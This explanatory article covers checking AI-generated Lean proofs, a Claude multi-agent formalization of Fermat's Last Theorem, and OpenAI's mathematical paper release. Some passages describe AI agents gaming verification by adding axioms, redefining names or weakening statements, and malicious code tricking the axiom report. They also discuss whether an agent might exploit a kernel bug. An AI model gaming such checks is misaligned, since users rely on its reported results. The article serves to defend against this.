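Any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation. A good one can be that the proof relies on a result from an earlier paper. On the Lean forum, Rute (2025) allowed for such cases but thought that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. By that rule of thumb, the eight extra axioms in *OPAL* would make a proof 256 times as hard to trust. That is too severe for eight small numerical calculations but about right for eight unproved lemmas in a new area of mathematics.

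In an existing project, running the axiom report before and after the agent's work helps separate axioms that were already there from those the agent introduced. A change in the list can also be harmless. One of Artificial Wasteland's test theorems used two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because Lean had started using a different library proof in the background.

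The axiom report also has a weakness, because it runs inside the same Lean session as the agent's code. Malicious code could add a theorem that the kernel never checked, or change how Lean interprets the statement. The comparator tool is designed for this situation, and the Lean Language Reference recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious.

To use comparator, the user writes the theorem in a trusted file, the challenge, with a `sorry` for the proof. The agent's work goes in another file, the solution. A short configuration file, like this one adapted from the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists what to compare:

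```json
{
  "theorem_names": ["infinitely_many_primes"],
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "enable_nanoda": true,
  "permitted_axioms": ["Classical.choice", "propext", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

Comparator builds the agent's file in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks the exported proof with a kernel outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can no longer interfere. It also confirms that the agent has proved the theorem in the challenge file and used only the permitted axioms. If `enable_nanoda` is on, a second kernel also checks the proof.

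The user should put the definitions in the challenge file too, so that the agent can't quietly replace them. But comparator can't detect errors in the challenge file itself. If the agent wrote the definition of `IsPrimeNumber` and the user copied it into the challenge without reading it, the check will pass even if the definition is wrong.

A solution can fail a comparison with the original problem even if the agent didn't cheat. Patel (2025) mentions solutions, some by Claude Code, that compiled without `sorry` but failed SafeVerify, a tool that makes this comparison. In the same forum discussion, another user asked how often such tools reject correct proofs over trivial differences in the files. When a check fails, it's worth reading the error before blaming the agent.

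### Does an independent checker agree?

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Until 2026 this was mostly a formality. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive integer n eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with n/2 when it is even and 3n + 1 when it is odd. The Lean code contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was wrong because it relied on a bug in the kernel.

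According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small example and reported the bug on 28 July. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. An OpenAI researcher then helped them look for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The system found several other mistakes in the kernel, and the developers fixed them all.

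The usual protection against such a bug is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It also accepted the Collatz file, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The file had to exploit a different bug in each kernel to fool both. De Moura advises people to keep using independent kernels and to keep them up to date.

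Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was more skeptical of independent checkers. After decades of work on proof assistants, he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. This criticism was fair when he published it on 30 July, but two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every one of the additional bugs. Because people had deliberately searched for those bugs, the result is little guide to how often a second kernel will help an ordinary user, but it does show that one can catch bugs the official kernel misses.

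Since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026, Lean has included a command for this, `lake check`. It exports the whole project and rechecks every proof with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel, inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also uses a version of that kernel with extra protection against memory errors, as well as four others:

| Kernel | How it differs from the official one |
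|---|---|
| nanoda | Separately written, in Rust |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, and close to the official design; its correctness proof was unfinished in October |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a finished proof that it is consistent |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm |

A proof checker that closely copies Lean's official kernel provides less protection against kernel bugs than one designed separately. The bug behind the false Collatz proof was also in lean4lean, which had copied that part of the kernel.

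`lake check` also prints a list of axioms, which is easy to misread. Artificial Wasteland ran it on a project whose only theorem used no axioms, and the command still listed all three standard ones because it reports the axioms of everything it exported, including Lean's basic library. To see which axioms a particular theorem depends on, one still needs `#print axioms`.

### What a verified checker adds

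Ordinary testing can find bugs in a kernel but can't show that none are left. Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent, supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Specifically, Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A proof of something false, such as 0 = 1, has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, the kind of bug found that summer.

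The extra safety adds little time. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer computer instructions than the official kernel. But exporting and rechecking everything at once won't work for the largest projects, some of which already exceed 50 million lines.

The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. The apparent circularity is a limited problem, because the proof could be wrong only if it had triggered a kernel bug, by accident or by design. Breitner and Claude also wrote it after the summer's bugs had come to light, when people were watching for proofs that did this.

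Con-leche also depends on the compiler that turns its Lean code into a running program, and on the software that program uses for tasks such as large-number arithmetic. A bug in either could still make it accept a wrong proof. Con-ron was made to address this, and uses Rust's compiler instead. The two are very unlikely to share the same bug, so a wrong proof would again probably need two separate faults to get past both.

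Trusting a Lean proof also means trusting Lean's logic. The proof that this logic is consistent assumes that a version of set theory is itself consistent, and nobody can prove that without assuming something at least as strong. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean proves exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, the very large sets mentioned earlier. A mathematician who accepts this set theory therefore has no further reason to distrust Lean's logic on such questions.

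Anyone who uses comparator relies on its sandbox and on the code that exports and compares the proofs, as well as on the kernels. The sandbox and this code are ordinary software and can have bugs.

For most users, a kernel bug is still the least likely reason for a false success. Agents regularly add axioms and write bad definitions. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried in 2026 that an agent might look for a kernel bug instead of doing the work. He had not yet seen one try this unless someone explicitly asked it to, and had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. His post appeared in December, after the summer's bug reports. This is one person's experience, and an attempt could go unnoticed, but Breitner works on Lean's checkers and would probably hear of any that someone noticed.

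### Which check catches which failure

| Failure | Caught by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | Compiler warning, axiom report, comparator | Reading only the agent's report |
| `sorry` in a lemma it uses | Axiom report, comparator | Looking for warnings on the theorem alone |
| Added axiom, or `native_decide` | Axiom report, comparator | Compiling, or searching the file for `sorry` |
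| Theorem that never went through the kernel | `lake check`, comparator | Compiling, axiom report |
| Statement weakened, or a name in it redefined | Comparator, with a challenge file the user trusts | Compiling, axiom report, `lake check` |
| Proof that relies on a kernel bug | An up-to-date independent kernel | The official kernel, if it has the bug |
| Definition that makes the theorem trivial | Only a reader, if the agent wrote the definition | Every automatic check |
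| Statement that was wrong from the start | Only a reader | Every automatic check |
| Lean theorem that isn't the paper's main result | Only a reader | Every automatic check |

The reader can be a person or an AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a project on the physics of gases in which human reviewers noticed that a theorem's "test class", the set of functions it used for testing, contained only the zero function. This made the theorem trivially true, and Lean had accepted it. An agent could have found the problem by looking for a non-trivial example.

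Lwin's system has a fresh AI session check the finished proof. The new session sees the task and the proof but not the first agent's explanations, and it looks for weakened statements, redefined names, unsupported assumptions and definitions that make the theorem trivial. The first agent can't edit the records of what has passed. If it stops before the proof passes, even if it says it has finished, the software sends it back to work with the latest errors.

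Lwin ran the system on 672 Putnam problems, and it accepted a proof of every one. The reviewer approved 662 on the first attempt and the other ten after a revision. The review cost $1.20 per problem, about a quarter of the total cost. Those problems came with Lean statements, and Mathlib already has most of the definitions they need. For a research paper, the agent has to write many of the definitions itself, so reading them will take up much more of the effort.

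## The Fermat's Last Theorem run from first lemma to last check

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run and long excerpts from the agents' reasoning, including several mistakes they made and corrected.

### How the agents shared the work

Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and has a research group at Columbia, wanted to see how far Claude could get with the theorem. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work.

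The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built. The platform stores every statement separately from its proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform. A proof may use other statements there, including ones not yet proved.

Here is a small example. If x⁶ + y⁶ = z⁶, then (x²)³ + (y²)³ = (z²)³, so a solution for exponent 6 would also give one for exponent 3. In Lean:

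```lean
import Mathlib

-- lower statement, still open
theorem flt_three (x y z : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    x ^ 3 + y ^ 3 ≠ z ^ 3 := by
  sorry

-- upper statement, proved from the lower one
theorem flt_six (x y z : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    x ^ 6 + y ^ 6 ≠ z ^ 6 := by
  intro h
  apply flt_three (x ^ 2) (y ^ 2) (z ^ 2) (pow_pos hx 2) (pow_pos hy 2)
  rw [← pow_mul, ← pow_mul, ← pow_mul]
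  exact h
```

On Prove2Me these would be separate entries, or "cards". One agent could prove `flt_six` right away while another worked on `flt_three`. As soon as `flt_three` had a proof, the platform would mark both as proved. The Fermat run worked this way with tens of thousands of cards, and the agents used the graph of open statements to decide what to prove next.

The agents could add intermediate statements without human approval. A false statement can't be proved, so it can't help prove the goal. An agent that suspects a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent built an argument on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

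It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the platform. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only variable that changed between failure and success. But Anthropic doesn't describe a controlled comparison, and Chen and colleagues say that in their own projects they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models. The early attempts also supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate.

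### Eleven days and 29,511 theorems

Dozens of agents took part, all running on an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. In total, they come to about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without boilerplate.

The agents produced about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The Next Web estimates that this output would cost $300,000 at the public price of Fable 5.1, or about $10 per theorem. The estimate leaves out the cost of the text the model read, and Anthropic presumably pays less than the public price for its own model.

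People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and no mathematics. They sometimes encouraged the agents or set priorities, as in "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the agents followed a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, so they didn't have to discover the proof. They also adapted 106 files from two existing Lean projects, one of them Buzzard's formalization of the theorem at Imperial College London.

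The proof assumes that the equation has a solution and uses that solution to build the Frey curve, which is an elliptic curve (a curve with an equation like y² = x³ − x). It then shows that the Frey curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and that no form with the required properties exists.

| Part of the proof | What it contributes | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's theorem | Certain data attached to the Frey curve do not split into simpler pieces | Day 5 |
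| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | A first link between the curve and a modular form | Day 11, 11:05 am |
| Modularity lifting (Wiles and Taylor) | Extends this link to the whole curve | Day 11, 10 pm |
| Ribet's theorem | Moves the modular form to a setting where none exists | Day 11, 10 pm |

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by Day 2 and more than 10,000 by Day 6. The last two parts in the table stayed open until the final minute because each depended on lower-level statements that were still unproved, so a list of the main results on the final evening would have made the project look half finished. When an agent proved the last of those statements, both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem followed within seconds.

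Buzzard notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier Lean proof handles the smaller ones, because it applies to the "regular" odd primes and the first prime that isn't regular is 37.

### Checking a statement in prose first

Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On Day 2, for example, Claude reviewed a list of the points with rational coordinates on the curve

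y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

The list contained (5, 9), (5, −10) and a "point at infinity". For x = 5 the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. The left side is 81 + 9 = 90 for y = 9, and 100 − 10 = 90 for y = −10, so both points are on the curve. Claude relied on the published classification of such curves, rather than its own proof, to rule out any other points. That was enough to decide that the statement was worth proving, but the Lean proof could not assume the classification.

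Relying on memory is riskier. On Day 8, Claude had to recall a "class number" for a test case and first thought it was 1. In one formula, the class number is how many fractions of the form 1/n must add up to a given total, here 5/12. No single fraction of that form equals 5/12, so the answer could not be 1. Claude noticed the mismatch but wavered, and at one point proposed trusting another agent's answer of 2. It then recalled a separate fact that confirmed the 2. That answer also fits the formula, since 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

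The checks saved time when they worked. On the morning of Day 9, an agent found that a statement in one branch of the proof was false. The agents corrected it, and less than three hours later they had proved the whole branch.

Some problems came from working in Lean and had nothing to do with whether a statement was true. On the evening of Day 9, a file failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors. Claude worked out that Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` both for a function on the complex numbers and for a family of groups, and that the file had opened both namespaces. The fix was to write the group's name in full.

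Claude chose most of these excerpts, picking moments that were important or where its reaction was notable. They are good evidence of the kinds of mistake agents make and how other agents can catch them. Because they were selected this way, they can't show how often a reviewer passed a false statement, or how many hours went into statements that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in the excerpts, so an argument in one may contain an error that nobody noticed. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the agents' notes.

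### Three mistakes

**Bounded denominators (Day 3).** Claude was planning a proof about modular functions, which have series expansions in a variable q. It had claimed that, for each function in a certain collection, the coefficients of the series have bounded denominators. This means that multiplying the series by a single whole number makes all its coefficients whole numbers.

Another agent objected. The function that settles the matter is 1/(pj + 1), where p is a prime and j is a well-known modular function whose series begins with 1/q. The problem is already visible if one keeps only that first term and puts 1/q in place of j:

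1/(p/q + 1) = q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

The denominators are p, p², p³ and so on, and no single number clears them all.

Claude checked the objection before accepting it. It expanded the function in powers of j, saw that this series makes no sense because its terms get worse instead of smaller, and then expanded the function correctly. It agreed its claim was false and gave up the planned proof, but added that the statement it had been trying to prove was "maybe still true".

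At 7:54 on the last morning, Day 11, Claude reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. Another agent had found a counterexample "by computing a case my [review] had argued instead of computed". Nobody had started proving the lemma yet.

The lemma belongs to a very technical part of the project, and the published excerpt doesn't include the counterexample, but the same kind of mistake is easy to make in school-level algebra. Suppose a lemma says that if a ≤ b, then a/c ≤ b/c for every c other than 0. A reviewer might accept it on the grounds that dividing both sides by the same number keeps them in order. But a = 2, b = 4 and c = −1 give −2 ≤ −4, which is false. The argument sounds right because it is close to a familiar rule, and the reviewer doesn't notice the missing condition that c is positive.

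**Cancelling on the wrong side (Day 11).** The third mistake came up twice on the last evening. It concerns maps between geometric objects whose points you can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Angles, with 360° counted as 0°, behave the same way and are easier to picture.

Let f and g be two ways of turning one angle into another. Does f equal g if the results agree after doubling? It depends on when the doubling happens:

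- If it comes first, so that f(2x) = g(2x) for every x, then f = g. Every angle is twice some other angle, so the equation covers all of them.
- If it comes last, so that 2f(x) = 2g(x) for every x, then f and g may differ. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 180°. Doubling gives 2x and 2x + 360°, which are the same angle.

At 5:51 pm, while checking a statement it wanted to use, Claude mistakenly cancelled a multiplication that came last. It noticed the error ("Wrong side!") and rearranged the calculation so that the multiplication came first. The statement turned out to be true.

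At 8:25 pm, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved as a reviewer. Claude reread its review and found that the review contained the same error. It had justified the cancellation with a fact that applies only when the multiplication comes first.

Claude then looked for a way to rescue the lemma. Cancelling at the end is valid if both maps preserve addition, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). That condition rules out g, since g(0°) is 180° instead of 0°. But the lemma did not require this condition. It allowed maps that, like g, shift every point by a fixed amount, so it was false. Claude wrote that it had been "wrong on two counts" and must post a correction promptly.

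The agents finished the theorem about an hour and a half later, so they must have repaired the lemma or done without it. The excerpts don't identify individual agents, so the one that caught the error at 5:51 may not be the one that had made it in the review. Either way, searching the earlier reviews for the same mistake would have been worthwhile once one agent had spotted it.

### Weeks that shrank to hours

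The agents were poor at predicting how long their own work would take:

| Task | Estimate | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem | 1–3 weeks, on the morning of Day 5 | Finished at about 9:40 that evening |
| A step in the Langlands–Tunnell part | Weeks, at noon on Day 10 | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Building the whole proof as one Lean project | About a week, on the night of Day 11 | Done within two days |

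The 7,300-line proof of the second result passed at the first attempt. Claude explained that the step took so little time mostly because a proof it had written the previous Friday already contained the hard part "in disguise". On the same day, a reviewer pointed out that another statement Claude had expected to be fairly hard followed in a few lines from two lemmas the agents had already proved. With so many agents adding lemmas, an estimate of a statement's difficulty could go out of date within hours.

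Another likely reason is that the model had learned how long such work takes from people, who would need weeks. But not every estimate was too long. On Day 4, Claude checked a lemma that another agent had estimated would take a few days, and found that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which was listed in the project's plan as months of work. The agents proved the central step of Ribet's theorem on Day 8 and the rest on Day 11.

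Claude was likely to pick surprises like these for the excerpts, so they don't show that agents always overestimate how long a step will take. Still, an agent's estimate of weeks for one step is not by itself a good reason to cancel a run.

### "Proved", pending a recheck

Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved just before 10:01 pm on 17 August. Within two minutes, several agents had read the status themselves, and one called it a "historic moment (modulo re-check)". Another saw it at 10:19 and decided to query the platform again before telling anyone.

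At 10:25 a team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. Claude answered that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", because the platform had compiled each proof separately, with unproved placeholders for the statements it relied on, like `flt_three` in the example above. The 29,511 successful checks therefore did not yet include a check of the complete proof.

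The links between the cards could contain a loop. If the proof of statement A uses B and the proof of B uses A, both proofs compile, even if A and B are false. A complete check has to rule out such loops and confirm that every chain ends in a statement with a full proof.

The rechecks came in stages:

1. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source, outside the platform. Claude had said that this check would compare each proof with the statement on its card, limit its axioms to the standard three plus the cards it declared, and look for loops.
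2. A day later, the team built everything as a single Lean project. This build fails if there is a `sorry` anywhere or if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.
3. On the released files, the team ran comparator, which matched the theorem to a trusted statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, the independent kernel. Nanoda ran with small published changes to make it faster, which left its rules alone.
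4. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator as well, on a machine that Anthropic provided, and reported that "it checks out".

The final theorem is linked to Mathlib's version and mentions only whole numbers and powers, so its meaning doesn't depend on the definitions the agents wrote along the way. The agents wrote thousands of these without any person approving them, and some may be odd or too narrow. A badly chosen definition could have made the theorem harder or impossible to prove.

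The axiom check also mattered. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake Lean proof only a few lines long. The proof exploits a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. When given an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled program returns the whole original. The proof uses both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derives Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

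The editor showed the usual sign of success. The bug was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Anthropic's proof used versions in that range. But the trick works only through `native_decide`, which adds its own axiom, and Anthropic's build would have failed on any extra axiom.

According to The Next Web, Buzzard also checked for cheating more directly by having an agent list every line in the project that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the results, about 100 lines, and found that they only defined a convenience tactic. He considers it extremely unlikely that the proof was completed with a hack, because the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs.

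Few other people can repeat the full check, because building the project from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. According to Buzzard, that is nearly 20 times as long as building Mathlib.

### What Claude thinks is wrong with the proof

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the human-written Lean code from Imperial College and to say what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude listed many defects, mostly as figures that others can check because the code is public.

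**The code is hard to read as mathematics.** Before publication, Anthropic removed the agents' comments, which mixed mathematical explanation with notes about the project. Many of the names are machine-generated. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's 1,500-line limit, compared with only two in Mathlib itself. The project's documentation says the code "has not been refereed as mathematics".

The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. This is sensible in a proof with one goal, but readers can't assume that "Ribet's theorem" in the files is the textbook theorem. The documentation warns against citing any of these versions as the general result.

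**Much of the code is duplicated.** About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another proof file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are exact copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The duplication is a side effect of the method that made the run possible. Each agent could prove a card without waiting for the others, but when it needed a small lemma, it often wrote its own copy.

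**The proof breaks easily when Lean changes.** Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those (19% of all proof files) needed individual repairs. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on Lean's computation, some up to 2,000 times the default and some with no limit. Mathlib, by comparison, has five such settings.

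These repairs matter mostly to people who want to build on the proof, because it will soon be hard to combine with newer work unless someone maintains it regularly.

Tidying the code wouldn't be enough to get it into Mathlib, whose rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Mathlib also already has about 3,000 proposed changes open, The Next Web reports. Claude suggests that people could rewrite some of the general parts for Mathlib, such as the theory of modular curves, using the agents' files as a reference.

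## How much a Lean check adds to the reliability of a result

Fermat's Last Theorem is a poor test of whether Lean makes mathematics more reliable, because hardly anyone doubted the proof. The Next Web reports that Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9% and says most number theorists would put it at 100%. By his estimate, a Lean proof can remove at most a 0.1% chance of error.

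The gain is much larger for a new result that few people have read. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra got three of ten research problems wrong. If a prose answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, a Lean proof of the right statement removes nearly all of that risk. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of new results, some with Lean proofs and some without, which can be used to test whether this holds in practice.

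### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. According to Leech and colleagues, the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI formalized only some of the results in this release, whereas two months earlier it had formalized every result it announced, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

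Published counts of how many of the papers come with Lean code differ. Leech and colleagues report a complete Lean proof for 42%. Buzzard, on the Xena blog, says around 45% came with some Lean code, but he also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem had its own paper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

These figures are closer than they look. "Some Lean code" is a looser standard than a complete proof, several papers can share one theorem, and OpenAI planned to add code over time. For about 38 of Buzzard's 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Excluding those leaves about 252, or 35% of 722, which is close to Quanta's figure. So somewhat under half of the papers had Lean code, and roughly a third had code that states the main result.

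On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

The three papers share one error, so they count as one failure for prose and none for Lean. If 40% to 45% of the papers have Lean code, an error in a randomly chosen paper has a 55% to 60% chance of being in one without it. Even three unrelated errors would all be in papers without Lean code about one time in five. Luck would become a poor explanation after about six unrelated errors, all in papers without Lean code, since 0.6⁶ is about 0.05.

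The two groups of papers also differ in subject. At least one of the withdrawn papers dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, whose Lean statement alone takes more than 10,000 lines. A paper like that was unlikely to get a Lean proof whether or not it was correct. And if the model tried to formalize a wrong argument and failed, the paper would have ended up in the group without Lean code, so that group should contain more errors.

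The 14 papers that needed repairs could be better evidence if we knew which of them had Lean code and whether each repair changed something the code covers.

Buzzard still counted only three retractions on 12 November, five weeks after the release, but this is weak evidence that the other papers are correct. Around 400 of the papers have no Lean code. If one in ten of those contained a serious error, the same rate as in the answers of the best system in First Proof's October round, about 40 would be wrong. Either OpenAI's model is far more accurate than that system, or few people have read the papers closely enough to find the errors. Many of the papers are long and very technical, so a lack of close reading probably explains much of the low count.

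The case for Lean therefore rests mostly on how it works. Lean catches sign errors because no tactic can prove a false equation such as (x − y)² = x² + 2xy + y². An author who had formalized the argument would have found the error before publishing.

### What the Lean code covers within a paper

One of the 38 exceptions is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture. The multiplicity of a point on a curve or surface is a whole number that measures how irregular the shape is there. It is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where a curve crosses itself. The paper claims a proof of the conjecture with no restriction on dimension, while the Lean code proves Corollary 5.4.

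Proving a corollary in Lean doesn't prove the theorem it follows from. For example, "12 is even" follows from "every multiple of 4 is even", but a Lean proof that 12 is even gives almost no evidence about multiples of 4 in general. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement", but the conjecture itself still depends on the prose reasoning.

A Lean proof covers the theorem it states and every lemma its proof uses, but not the paper's remarks, further corollaries or introduction. Suppose a paper proves in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, then remarks that the sum is always a multiple of 4. The remark is false, since 2 + 4 = 6, but someone who knows only that the paper "has a Lean proof" could easily trust it as much as the theorem. The Lean proof doesn't cover the prose proof either, since the two may take different routes.

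In the best case, the code states the main result briefly and in terms that Mathlib already defines. One of OpenAI's papers, 199 pages long, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long, and for the zeta function it comes down to this:

```lean
∀ s : ℂ, 7 / 8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
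```

Here `s.re` is the real part of the complex number s. Lean treats 7/8 as a real number because the formula compares it with `s.re`, so the problem with 3/2 does not arise. A reader who trusts Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta` can check this line in a minute and skip the 199 pages. Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the release that cite the result, and those papers can rely on it too.

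A paper without a complete Lean proof is no more reliable than the results it borrows. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new papers in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%. The sign error spread from one paper to two others through this kind of dependence.

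Most of this checking had not happened by mid-November. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had not yet run his four tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to believe any of the tests would fail.

### Errors in published human papers

Formalizing older mathematics is another way to measure what a Lean check adds, because other people have already reviewed the papers. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo on five papers from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Theo compares every step with the paper's literal definitions, and in one of the five it found a gap in the published proof, meaning a step that the written argument doesn't justify. A theorem can be true even if its proof has a gap, and in this case Theo still finished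 a Lean proof of the main theorem, assuming some results from earlier work.

The company Axiom found many more errors while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Quanta Magazine reports 96 in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. They did not invalidate the classification, but they matter to anyone who wants to use a particular lemma from those papers. Most of the false theorems in the *Annals of Mathematics* described earlier were also easy to fix, needing only a trivial extra assumption.

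Judging by formalization projects, published papers seem to contain a fair number of small mistakes and few false main theorems. However, people prefer to formalize theorems they already believe, so these projects are a biased sample. Readers had also used the classification for decades and would probably have noticed if it were badly wrong, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to AI papers that are a few weeks old.

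Occasionally, a Lean check settles a real doubt. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. The first version had problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages, and few people could check all of it. The proof passed a formal check in November 2026. Helfgott expected that result, but other mathematicians learned much more from the check than from the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

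A formalization can also be poor. Quanta Magazine describes a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks but was full of errors. By contrast, independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work.

### Checked parts as fixed points in a long paper

A mathematician can benefit from Lean before a proof is completely formalized. Taylor, the mathematician who learned to check formalizations in about 10 hours of classes, uses Lean to set up "checkpoints" while a paper is still in progress. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six largely separate parts, such as energy estimates. The parts must all fit together at the end, which Taylor finds stressful.

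Suppose a result has six parts, each with a 5% chance of a serious error. The chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If Lean has checked four of them, the chance rises to 0.95², or about 90%. An error in the second part also takes much less work to fix if it is found before anyone has built the other four on it. Taylor says that checkpoints let authors take bigger risks and be more creative.

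A Lean check covers a result only in the exact form that was checked. If Lean checked an estimate for smooth functions, and a later prose step applies it to |x|, which has a corner at 0, the check does not cover that use. Whoever writes the later step, human or agent, should copy the hypotheses from the Lean statement instead of working from memory.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues want to reuse checked results across papers. Theo writes each borrowed result as a labelled axiom with a link to its source. If somebody later proves the result in Lean, that proof can replace the axiom. Human reviewers still have to confirm that the two papers state the result in the same way. For a paper like the one on Hilbert's tenth problem, the list of axioms would show at once which other papers it depends on.

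### The Riemann hypothesis, in Lean before prose

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. There was no paper because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

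*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files and found no comments. Alpöge admits in the note to not having mastered large parts of the argument. The Lean proof was accepted within about a day, whereas a prose proof published on those terms would have had little chance of acceptance.

The statement was already in Mathlib, and apart from its layout it looks like this:

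```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- zeta is undefined at 1
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

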